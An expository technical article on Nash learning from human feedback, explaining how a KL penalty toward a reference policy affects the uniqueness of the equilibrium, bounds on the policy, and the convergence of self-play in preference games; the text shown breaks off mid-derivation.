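# KL penalties toward a reference policy in preference games: convergence, instability and the choice of reference

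## Background: preference games, equilibria and the reference policy

A preference game is a two-player game used to fine-tune language models on human judgements. Both players answer the same prompt, a judge picks the answer it prefers, and training searches for a way of answering that no rival beats more than half the time. Training usually also penalizes both players for moving away from a fixed starting model, and the standard penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty affects whether training converges and which model it produces.

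Preference games grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns from their choices to score responses, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. Preference games use the comparisons without reducing them to scores, because a group's preferences may not fit on a single scale.

### Preferences that no score can represent

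A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model answers with $y$. A real prompt has a huge number of possible responses, but most of the theory assumes one fixed prompt and a finite list of responses. Three responses are enough to illustrate much of it.

A *preference model* takes two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and returns $P(y \succ y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. The probabilities $P(y \succ y')$ and $P(y' \succ y)$ add up to one, and $P(y \succ y) = 1/2$. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting with a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better, then correcting it by supervised learning on human choices.

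The reward model in RLHF relies on the stronger Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has a score $r(y)$ and that the difference between two scores determines the preference probability. If one response scores one point higher than another, 73% of people prefer it. Under this assumption preferences are always transitive, so if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C.

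Groups break this rule easily, even when every member obeys it. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, which comes down to these rankings:

- the first person ranks C above A above B;
- the second ranks B above C above A;
- the third ranks A above B above C.

Two of three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can follow all three majorities, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A.

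How often preference cycles occur depends on what one assumes about the population. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) randomly drew the share of a population holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and found a cycle in about 6% of draws. They also proved that the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that people draw their rankings independently from a model in which no response is overwhelmingly more popular than another. This assumption seems more plausible for a shortlist of decent answers than for everything a model could write, which includes gibberish. Earlier work cited in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also found cyclic preferences in human data.

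### The preference game and its equilibrium

In the preference game each player picks a policy. If the first picks $\pi$ and the second picks $\pi'$, the first receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the average of $P(y \succ y')$ when $y$ comes from $\pi$ and $y'$ from $\pi'$. The second receives $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$, so the payoffs always sum to one and the game is *constant-sum*.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists here. Since the two players are interchangeable, there is an equilibrium in which both use the same policy $\pi^*$, and that policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent.

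Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest preference game with a cycle. A win pays 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0. The payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| **paper** | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **scissors** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move with probability 1/3. Every move earns 1/2 against that policy. If a player instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper earns $1/2 \times 1 + 1/4 \times 1/2 + 1/4 \times 0 = 0.625$.

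Liu and colleagues prove that, when preferences have no ties, the form of the equilibrium depends on whether there is a *Condorcet winning response*, one that a majority prefers to each alternative. If there is, the unique equilibrium is to give that response every time; otherwise, every equilibrium mixes several responses. A cycle among some of the responses is therefore not enough to guarantee a mixed equilibrium like the one above. In an example they construct with four responses, the first three form a cycle, but a majority prefers the fourth to each of them, so the equilibrium is to give the fourth every time.

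The mixed equilibrium is not a fair sample of opinion. With two responses and a 51% majority for the first, the equilibrium policy always gives the first response and never the one the other 49% prefer. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on correcting this by transforming the preference probabilities before using them as payoffs: no smooth and learnable transformation can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target distribution, even when Bradley-Terry holds.

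*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) traces the preference game to 2015 work by Dudík and colleagues on learning from pairwise comparisons, where the equilibrium policy is called the *von Neumann winner*. Munos and colleagues brought the game to language models in a paper first circulated in 2023, and coined the name Nash learning from human feedback.

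### The reference policy and the KL divergence

The *reference policy*, written $\mu$, is the model from which departures cost something. It is usually the model as it stood before preference training, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

The quantity $\log \pi(y)/\mu(y)$ inside the sum is the *log-ratio* of the response $y$. It is positive when $\pi$ produces $y more often than $\mu$ does, and negative when $\pi$ produces it less often. The divergence is the average log-ratio over responses produced by $\pi$, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same.

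If there are two responses, with $\mu = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $\pi = (0.9, 0.1)$, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) = 0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$, using natural logarithms. Swapping the arguments gives about 0.51, so their order matters. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) calls the version with $\pi$ first the *reverse* KL and the other the *forward* KL. RLHF usually uses the reverse KL, and work on preference games adopted it.

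The direction matters most at the extremes. If the reference gives two responses with equal probability, $\mu = (0.5, 0.5)$, a policy that drops one of them entirely, $\pi = (1, 0)$, has a divergence of only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. But the divergence can be arbitrarily large when the policy moves toward a response that the reference rarely gives. For $\pi = (0.5, 0.5)$, the divergence is about 1.6 if $\mu$ gives the second response one time in a hundred, about 6.2 if it does so one time in a million, and infinite if it never does. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out that, under the penalty, the policy cannot give a response to which the reference assigns zero probability.

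RLHF uses the divergence in a one-sided way, since it has only one policy to restrain. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu),$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits Jaques and colleagues, in 2019, with the idea of using a copy of the initial model for this. The worry was that a reward model is only an approximation. A language model that pursues the score without restraint finds the places where the approximation fails, and may end up writing nonsense that scores well. Implementations usually estimate the penalty token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), as the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

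These differences add up over a response. If the reference assigns each of 200 tokens a probability 10% lower than the trained model does, the log-ratio of the whole response is about 21, so the trained model is more than a billion times as likely as the reference to write it.

Nash learning from human feedback penalises each player for diverging from $\mu$. In the version that Munos and colleagues define, a player's payoff is its win rate, minus $\tau$ times its own divergence from $\mu$, plus $\tau$ times its opponent's, so the two payoffs still sum to one. They proved that this penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. This *penalised equilibrium*, which some papers call the regularised Nash equilibrium or the quantal response equilibrium, generally differs from the *original equilibrium* of the game without penalties.

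Two motives have been given for the KL penalty toward the reference policy. The first is that it keeps the policy where the preference model is more accurate. A perfect learner with unlimited data would produce a model that is right about every pair of responses, but a model trained on limited data is better on responses like those it saw in training, which often come from the reference policy. This motive weakens as people compare more responses from newer policies. The second motive is safety, since the developer sometimes knows that the reference is safe and wants the new policy to stay close to it. The strength of this motive depends on how safe the reference is. Both motives concern the quality of the resulting policy rather than whether an algorithm can find the equilibrium, but the penalty also matters a great deal for finding it.

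The same paper tested the method on text summarisation, with the supervised model as the reference and the large language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge in the final comparison. Every model trained on preferences beat the reference in at least 94% of comparisons, and the best of them beat an RLHF model in about 60%. Munos and colleagues warn against reading much into the 60% figure, because the two approaches learned from different preference models and nobody had tuned the settings carefully.

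### Moving toward the equilibrium and measuring the distance

To train a policy one needs numbers that can change freely, and probabilities cannot, since they must stay positive and sum to one. The usual device is to give each response a *logit* $\theta_y$, which can be any real number, and to turn logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\exp(\theta_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\theta_{y'})}.$$

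Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that response's odds against each of the others by $e \approx 2.72$, while adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A language model applies the softmax to each next token, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Most of the theory instead uses the *tabular* setting, in which every response has its own logit. A softmax never returns exactly zero, so a neural reference policy does not produce infinite divergences, but it does produce extremely small probabilities and therefore extremely large log-ratios.

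*Mirror descent* is the basic way of improving such a policy step by step. Each step looks for the policy that does best against the current opponent after subtracting a KL cost for leaving the current policy. When the opponent is a copy of the current policy $\pi_t$, and there is no reference penalty yet, the step is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \left[ \eta \, P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t) \right],$$

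where $\eta$ is the step size. The solution is simple: add $\eta$ times each response's win rate against $\pi_t$ to its logit, then apply the softmax. The KL term in this formula has a different job from the penalty toward $\mu$. It measures distance from wherever the policy happens to be now, so it limits the length of a step and leaves the game itself alone. The penalty toward $\mu$ stays in the payoff permanently and moves the equilibrium.

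*Exploitability* measures how far a policy is from equilibrium by how much the best reply to it improves on an even result. Tiapkin and colleagues define it as 1/2 minus the policy's worst-case payoff. The rock-heavy policy $(1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$ has exploitability $0.625 - 0.5 = 0.125$. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, instead report a *duality gap*, which adds the gains available to both sides and so is exactly twice as large in a symmetric game. Either measure can be computed for the original game or the penalised one, and the values can differ. With a very strong penalty and the rock-heavy policy as reference, the penalised equilibrium is almost identical to the reference, so its exploitability is zero in the penalised game but close to 0.125 in the original.

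A mirror descent step can raise exploitability. Against the rock-heavy policy, rock, paper and scissors have win rates of 0.5, 0.625 and 0.375, and a step from that policy with $\eta = 1$ leads to roughly $(0.498, 0.282, 0.220)$. The probability of paper rises, as it should, but the probability of scissors, the only reply that beats paper, falls, and exploitability rises from 0.125 to about 0.139. Without a penalty, repeated steps of this kind circle the equilibrium.

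Papers on these games therefore distinguish two kinds of convergence. In *average-iterate* convergence, the average of all the policies so far approaches the equilibrium. In *last-iterate* convergence, the current policy does. The average can converge even while the current policy remains as exploitable as the game allows. For example, a player who cycles evenly through pure rock, pure paper and pure scissors has an average policy of 1/3 each, which is the equilibrium, but an opponent who knows the current policy can always win. Many classical methods for solving games guarantee only average-iterate convergence.

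The average is of little practical use for a large language model because, as Zhou and colleagues note, it would require storing every past model and running all of them. A single response could be drawn by running one past model picked at random, but all of them would still have to be stored. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so storing the models from a thousand training steps would take 140 terabytes. Averaging the parameters takes little memory or compute, but a network with averaged parameters does not in general produce the averaged probabilities. Munos and colleagues tried a running average of parameters in one of their algorithms and describe it as a first-order approximation to the mixture of past policies.

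## Writing the objective and showing that it has one equilibrium

When both players pay for leaving the reference policy, the first player's payoff is

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) + \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi', \mu).$$

The first player chooses $\pi$ to maximize the objective, and the second chooses $\pi'$ to minimize it. The second term, after the win rate, subtracts the first player's penalty, which is its divergence from the reference policy multiplied by $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$, one more unit of divergence lowers the objective as much as losing ten percentage points of win rate. The third term adds the opponent's penalty.

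The credit looks odd, since the first player has no influence over it and can ignore it when choosing a policy. It is there to keep the accounts balanced. The second player receives one minus the first player's payoff, which works out as

$$P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi', \mu) + \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu).$$

This is the same formula with the two policies swapped, so the penalised game is still symmetric. If both players use the same policy, the penalties cancel and each receives 1/2.

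Munos and colleagues also write the payoff for a single pair of responses, replacing each player's divergence with the log-ratio of that player's response. Suppose the first player's response has a log-ratio of 3, the second player's has a log-ratio of 1, and the judge is certain to prefer the first response. At $\tau = 0.1$, the first player receives $1 - 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8$ and the second receives 0.2.

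### Responses that the reference never gives

The objective is undefined when both players sometimes give responses that $\mu$ never gives. Both divergences from $\mu$ are then infinite, and the first player's payoff becomes minus infinity plus infinity. If only the first player gives such responses, its payoff is minus infinity. If only the second player does, the first player's payoff is plus infinity.

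The remedy is to allow only policies that stay within the *support* of $\mu$, the set of responses to which $\mu$ gives positive probability. With finitely many responses, every divergence is then finite. Some papers instead assume that the reference has *full support*, so that it gives every response positive probability, as any softmax policy does.

### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the shape of the payoff. With the opponent fixed, the win rate $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is an average weighted by $\pi(y)$, so it is linear in $\pi$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu)$ is strictly convex, so an even mixture of two different policies has a smaller divergence than the average of their divergences. Subtracting it makes the first player's payoff strictly *concave* in $\pi$, so the payoff from a mixture is higher than the average of the payoffs from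 its parts. The opponent's penalty enters with the opposite sign and makes the same function strictly convex in $\pi'$.

A minimax theorem that Sion proved in 1958 covers functions of this kind. It implies that the first player does equally well whether it commits to a policy before the opponent or after. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, find the value of the game by trapping it between two equal numbers:

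$$\frac{1}{2} \;\ge\; \max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') \;=\; \min_{\pi'} \max_\pi P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}.$$

The left inequality holds because the second player can limit the payoff to 1/2 by copying the first player's policy. The right inequality holds because the first player can likewise guarantee 1/2 by copying the second. The equality in the middle follows from Sion's theorem. Some policy $\pi^*$ therefore guarantees at least 1/2 against every opponent, and since the game is symmetric, the two players are in equilibrium when both use $\pi^*$.

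To prove uniqueness, Munos and colleagues use a 1965 theorem by Rosen, which compares the slopes of the payoffs at two candidate equilibria, $(\pi_1, \pi_1')$ and $(\pi_2, \pi_2')$. At the first, the first player cannot gain by moving from $\pi_1$ toward $\pi_2$, so its payoff does not slope upward in that direction. At the second, it cannot gain by moving from $\pi_2$ toward $\pi_1$. The same holds for the second player, so none of the four slopes is positive.

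Now add the four slopes together. All the win rates cancel, because $P(y \succ y') + P(y' \succ y) = 1$ for every pair of responses. What remains comes from the penalties:

$$\tau \left[ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_1, \pi_2) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2, \pi_1) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_1', \pi_2') + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2', \pi_1') \right].$$

A sum of four numbers that are not positive cannot be positive, and a sum of divergences cannot be negative. Both hold only if every divergence is zero, so the two candidates are the same. (The slopes are finite because an equilibrium policy gives every response in the support of $\mu$ some probability. The penalty is infinitely steep at zero, so reintroducing a dropped response always pays.)

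If $\tau = 0$, the sum is zero for any two pairs of policies, so the argument cannot rule out multiple equilibria. The original game can have many. For example, if the judge treats two paraphrased responses identically, a player can split its probability between them in any proportion without leaving equilibrium.

Convexity of the penalty guarantees a unique equilibrium only when it is strict. A penalty of zero is convex, and the game without a penalty can have several equilibria. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to penalties other than KL, but its short proof derives both existence and uniqueness from convexity and Sion's theorem, which together guarantee only existence. Its conclusion is still correct because the paper assumes elsewhere that the penalty curves at least as strongly as negative entropy, $\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$, which is strictly convex.

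The proof above treats a whole response as one choice. A language model makes many choices in sequence, and the payoff need not be concave in their separate probabilities, since the probability of a conversation is a product of them. Lang and colleagues extend the result to conversations of several turns. For any two policies, they construct a third that reaches each point in the conversation with the average of the two original probabilities. They show that this policy does at least as well as the average of the two, which is enough to apply Sion's theorem. They prove uniqueness by showing that their training algorithm produces a single sequence of policies that converges to any equilibrium of the penalised game. A sequence cannot have two limits, so there is only one equilibrium. Their setting also covers a single response written token by token, with each token counted as a turn.

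None of this guarantees that a particular neural network can represent the equilibrium, or that only one setting of its parameters produces it.

### A formula for the equilibrium

The best reply to a fixed opponent $\pi'$ has an explicit form. Define a policy $q$ by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the response's win rate:

$$q(y) = \frac{\mu(y) \exp\left(P(y \succ \pi')/\tau\right)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \mu(y) \exp\left(P(y \succ \pi')/\tau\right).$$

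Solving the first equation for the win rate and substituting it into the payoff gives

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) = \tau \log Z - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, q).$$

Only the last term depends on the player's policy $\pi$, so the best reply is $\pi = q$, which makes the divergence zero. Any other policy gives an objective value exactly $\tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, q)$ lower.

At the equilibrium each player is already using its best reply to a copy of itself, so

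$$\pi^*(y) \propto \mu(y) \exp\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum. In terms of logits, the equilibrium adds $P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau$ to the reference logit of each response. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that this form depends on both the KL penalty and the constant sum. The penalty produces the exponential. The constant sum lets one equation stand in for two, so an algorithm can store a single policy instead of one for each player.

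RLHF has a similar formula, with a fixed score $r(y)$ in place of the win rate, so the right-hand side is known once the scores are known. In the preference game, a response's win rate depends on the opponent's policy, so $\pi^*$ appears on both sides and one usually has to find it by iteration.

With only two responses the dependence disappears. Let $a$ be the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2, and let $p$ be the equilibrium probability of response 1. Against an opponent who gives response 1 with probability $p$, the two win rates are $p/2 + a(1-p)$ and $(1-a)p + (1-p)/2$. Their difference is $a - 1/2$, whatever $p$ is. Writing $\operatorname{logit} p$ for $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\mu_1$ for the reference probability of response 1, the equation becomes

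$$\operatorname{logit} p = \operatorname{logit} \mu_1 + \frac{a - 1/2}{\tau}.$$

With $a = 0.9$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\mu_1 = 0.01$, the reference contributes $-4.60$ to the log-odds of response 1 and the preference contributes $4$, so $p$ is about 0.36. Although nine people in ten prefer response 1, the equilibrium policy gives response 2 most of the time, because the reference gives response 1 only 1% of the time. In the original game, the only equilibrium is to give response 1 every time.

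Three responses in a cycle show the general case. Take rock-paper-scissors with the rock-heavy reference $(1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$ and $\tau = 0.1$. Solving the equation numerically gives a policy of about $(0.35, 0.37, 0.28)$, which one can check by putting its win rates back into the formula:

| | reference $\mu(y)$ | win rate against $\pi^*$ | $\mu(y)\exp(\text{win rate}/\tau)$ | share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
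| **rock** | 0.50 | 0.459 | 49 | 0.35 |
| **paper** | 0.25 | 0.533 | 52 | 0.37 |
| **scissors** | 0.25 | 0.508 | 40 | 0.28 |

Paper beats this policy more than half the time, so the policy is not an equilibrium of the original game. It is an equilibrium of the penalised game because playing paper more often would increase the divergence penalty by more than it would increase the win rate.

### How far the equilibrium can lie from the reference

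The log-ratio has no upper or lower bound in general, but it does at the equilibrium. Taking logarithms in the formula gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)} = \frac{P(y \succ \pi^*)}{\tau} - \log Z.$$

The first term on the right lies between 0 and $1/\tau$, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. $Z$ is an average of exponentials of such terms, so $\log Z$ lies in the same range. Their difference is therefore at most $1/\tau$ in absolute value.

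There is a bound on the divergence as well. If the opponent switches from $\pi^*$ to the reference, it pays no penalty, yet it still cannot push the equilibrium player below 1/2. Hence $P(\pi^* \succ \mu) - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \mu) \ge 1/2$, which rearranges to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \mu) \;\le\; \frac{P(\pi^* \succ \mu) - 1/2}{\tau} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\tau}.$$

Lang and colleagues use the same argument to prove this for whole conversations. The middle expression is often much smaller than the general bound. At $\tau = 0.1$, an equilibrium policy that beats the reference 70% of the time has a divergence of at most 2, compared with 5 under the general bound. In the two-response example, the divergence is about 0.99 and the middle expression is about 1.38. The log-ratio of response 1 is about 3.6, and its limit is 10.

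We can tighten the lower limit on the log-ratio. The average win rate of $\pi^*$ against itself is 1/2, so averaging the equation for the log-ratio over responses from $\pi^*$ gives $\log Z = 1/(2\tau) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \mu)$. Since the KL divergence is never negative, $\log Z$ is at most $1/(2\tau)$, and no log-ratio is below $-1/(2\tau)$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the equilibrium can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference, but it can reduce its probability by a factor of at most about 148.

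These limits apply to a complete response of any length, so the earlier example of a 200-token response with a log-ratio of about 21 cannot occur at an equilibrium with $\tau = 0.1$. They also do not depend on the reference probabilities, so they hold even for a response that $\mu$ gives one time in a billion. The equilibrium is therefore well behaved at moderate values of $\tau$, but the policies an algorithm passes through on the way there are not guaranteed to satisfy the limits. At $\tau = 0.01$, the upper limit is a factor of $e^{100}$, which is too large to be a useful constraint.

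### Penalising only one player

A developer who cares only about the deployed model might penalise that model and leave its opponent unpenalised. The payoff is then $P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu)$, with no credit for the opponent's divergence. This has some appeal because a policy that can withstand unrestricted opponents is more valuable than one that can only withstand opponents that also stay near the reference.

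It works surprisingly well in rock-paper-scissors. With the same rock-heavy reference and $\tau = 0.1$, the penalised player plays each move exactly one third of the time, as in the original equilibrium. If it leaned toward rock, the unpenalised opponent would switch entirely to paper, and at this $\tau$ the player would lose more from the drop in its win rate than it would gain from the smaller penalty. The opponent's equilibrium policy is about $(0.33, 0.38, 0.29)$.

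In the two-response example, the unpenalised opponent always gives response 1. The penalised player's best reply does not depend on the opponent, so it still gives response 1 only 36% of the time. It wins about 24% of comparisons, whereas it would win half if both players were penalised.

In both examples the two players have different policies at equilibrium, so a single model playing against itself cannot represent the equilibrium, and training needs a second model. The unpenalised opponent is also hard to train against. Its payoff is linear in its own policy, so some single response is always a best reply, and which response that is can change abruptly. Against $(0.34, 0.33, 0.33)$ the best reply is to always play paper, and against $(0.33, 0.34, 0.33)$ it is to always play scissors. A penalised opponent would barely change its policy between the two.

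The equilibrium may also not be unique, though only the unpenalised player's policy can vary. For example, if the judge is indifferent between all responses, the penalised player must play $\mu$ in equilibrium, but the unpenalised player can play any policy. If both players were penalised in this example, both would play $\mu$.

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use a related game to train two language models to find comparisons on which a group of preference models disagree. A "Leader" writes a response that should provoke little disagreement, and a "Follower" reads it and writes an alternative that should provoke as much as possible. Each has its own reference policy and penalty strength. They prove that an equilibrium exists even when both penalty strengths are zero, but their proof of uniqueness requires both strengths to be positive and both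 reference policies to have full support.

Their proof uses the best-reply calculation twice. If the Follower's strength is positive, it has exactly one best reply to each response it might read. The Leader then faces an ordinary optimisation problem, which has exactly one solution if the Leader's strength is also positive. A player whose strength is zero can have several equally good policies. The Follower sees the Leader's response before it answers, so its best reply does not depend on how often the Leader gives that response. Both policies therefore have explicit formulas. The preference game has no such order of play, so the result is only an analogy for it.

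The Leader and the Follower may have different penalty strengths, and the players in a preference game could too. As long as both strengths are positive, the payoff is still strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other, so there is still only one equilibrium. But the two players would in general use different policies at that equilibrium, as the two-response formula shows when each player has its own $\tau$. To reach the equilibrium by training one model against a copy of itself, a developer therefore also has to give both players the same strength and the same reference.

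## Deciding whether a penalty is needed for convergence

Training may not reach an equilibrium even if it is unique. In rock-paper-scissors, the mirror descent step from the background section moves the policy away from the only equilibrium.

### Why plain self-play circles

Plain self-play repeats that step with no penalty toward the reference, each time adding $\eta$ times each response's win rate against the current policy $\pi_t$ to its logit. To see where this leads, take the equilibrium $\pi^*$ and follow the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t)$. One step changes it by

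$$\log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)} \;-\; \eta \sum_y \pi^*(y)\, P(y \succ \pi_t).$$

The second sum is the win rate of $\pi^*$ against $\pi_t$, which in rock-paper-scissors is 1/2 for every $\pi_t$. The first term is at least $\eta/2$, because the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average, and a policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2. So the divergence never falls, and it rises at every step except at the equilibrium, the only policy against which all three moves have the same win rate. From the rock-heavy policy $(1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$, a step with $\eta = 1$ raises the divergence from about 0.057 to about 0.061.

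Smaller steps slow the drift but cannot reverse it, since the rise is roughly $\eta^2/2$ times the variance of the win rates. Near the equilibrium, with $\eta = 1$, the policy's distance from it grows by about 4% per step and a loop takes about 22 steps, so each loop is about 2.4 times as wide as the last. With $\eta = 0.1$, a loop takes about 218 steps and is 9% wider than the last.

In the limit of infinitely small steps, the divergence stays constant and the policy repeats the same loop forever. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version of this for two players with separate policies. If some equilibrium gives every action positive probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. "Regularized" in the title refers to the term that limits each step, and the paper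 shows that replacing the KL divergence in that term with another measure does not stop the cycling.

With steps of finite size, the spiral in rock-paper-scissors widens until the policy approaches the boundary, where some move has probability zero. This is common in zero-sum games. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) reviews earlier proofs that the update approaches the boundary even when the equilibrium uses every action. Randomness does not prevent this. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that in a stochastic version, once the policies leave a given region of the interior, their expected return time is infinite.

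Cycling does not occur when one response is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each alternative. The game then has a unique equilibrium without mixing, the only case in which Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that their dynamics can converge. With two responses and a 90% majority for the first, plain self-play at $\eta = 1$ adds 0.4 to the log-odds of the first response at every step, which can raise its probability from 1% to 99% in 23 steps. Cycling is a problem for prompts where the equilibrium mixes several responses.

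### Why the average converges anyway

Add up the changes in the log-odds between two responses $y$ and $y'$ over $T$ steps. The win rates add up too, so the total depends only on the average policy $\bar\pi$:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{T+1}(y)}{\pi_{T+1}(y')} - \log\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_1(y')} = \eta T \left[P(y \succ \bar\pi) - P(y' \succ \bar\pi)\right].$$

On a closed loop, the left side stays bounded, so the bracket must shrink in proportion to $1/T$. As $T$ grows, the win rates of all responses against the average policy approach the same value, so the average policy approaches an equilibrium. With finite steps, the left side can grow as the spiral widens, so a longer run needs a smaller $\eta$.

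*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves that after $T$ steps with $\eta = \sqrt{D/T}$, the average policy has a duality gap of at most $4\sqrt{D/T}$, where $D$ is the largest possible divergence from the initial policy. For the rock-heavy start, $D = \log 4$, so the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 220,000 steps. This is a worst-case bound, and the average policy may reach that gap much sooner.

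Some well-known methods for language models have only this kind of guarantee. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) trains a policy against itself with reinforcement learning based on mirror descent. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that its average policy converges while its current policy cycles around the equilibrium. SPPO, a different method, estimates each response's win rate $\hat{p}$ and fits the log-ratio between the new policy and the old one to $\eta(\hat{p} - 1/2)$. This approximates the same logit update and also has a guarantee only for the average policy, but SPPO and similar methods deploy the last one.

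Storing the models needed for the average may be practical, since Zhang and colleagues note that such training often runs for only about three rounds. A developer could keep all three models and pick one at random for each response. But at $T = 3$ their bound on the duality gap is $2.3\sqrt{D}$, which exceeds 1 because $D$ is at least $\log 2$ when there are two or more responses. The duality gap in a preference game can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at three rounds. Cycling may also matter little in such a short run, since at $\eta = 1$ three steps near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors increase the distance from it by only about 13%.

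### What the penalty adds

The win rates cannot bring the policy closer to equilibrium because they only push it sideways. To make this precise, take two policies $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$, and write $P\pi$ for the list of each response's win rate against $\pi$. Moving from $\pi$ to $\hat\pi$ changes that list by $P(\hat\pi - \pi)$. The inner product of this change with the move itself is

$$\langle \hat\pi - \pi,\; P(\hat\pi - \pi) \rangle = 0.$$

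The win rates cancel, as in the uniqueness proof, because the two win probabilities for each pair of responses add up to one and the changes in probability sum to zero.

The penalty does not cancel. Its slope at response $y$ is $\tau \log \pi(y)/\mu(y)$, plus a constant that makes no difference. Between the two policies the reference drops out, and the inner product becomes

$$\tau \left\langle \hat\pi - \pi,\; \log \hat\pi - \log \pi \right\rangle = \tau\left[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi, \pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \hat\pi)\right].$$

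By a standard inequality, the right side is at least $\tau$ times the squared distance between the policies, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A game is *monotone* if this inner product is never negative, and *strongly monotone* if it is at least a positive constant times the squared distance. The original game is only monotone. *The Harder Path* (2026) explains that regularisation makes it strongly monotone, much as adding a strongly convex term to a convex function makes the function strongly convex.

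Strong monotonicity turns the closed loop into an inward spiral. With infinitely small steps and the penalised equilibrium as $\pi^*$, the divergence now changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t) = -\tau\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t, \pi^*)\right].$$

It therefore falls at least as fast as $e^{-\tau t}$ for any preferences, provided the reference and the initial policy have full support. Finite steps still push the policy outward, so convergence depends on whether the penalty pulls it inward faster.

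### How large a step the penalty allows

Rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference separates this question from the penalty's effect on the answer, because the penalised and original equilibria are both uniform. The *simultaneous mirror update* takes a mirror descent step on the penalised payoff, with both copies of the policy moving at once:

$$\theta_{t+1}(y) = (1 - \eta\tau)\,\theta_t(y) + \eta\tau \log\mu(y) + \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t).$$

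Near the uniform policy, a small change in the logits that sums to zero produces a change one third as large in the probabilities. The payoff table turns that change by a quarter turn and multiplies its length by $\sqrt{3}/2$. The combined sideways push is $\sqrt{3}/6 \approx 0.289$ times the original deviation. If $i$ stands for a quarter turn, each step multiplies a deviation by

$$1 - \eta\tau \pm 0.289\,\eta i,$$

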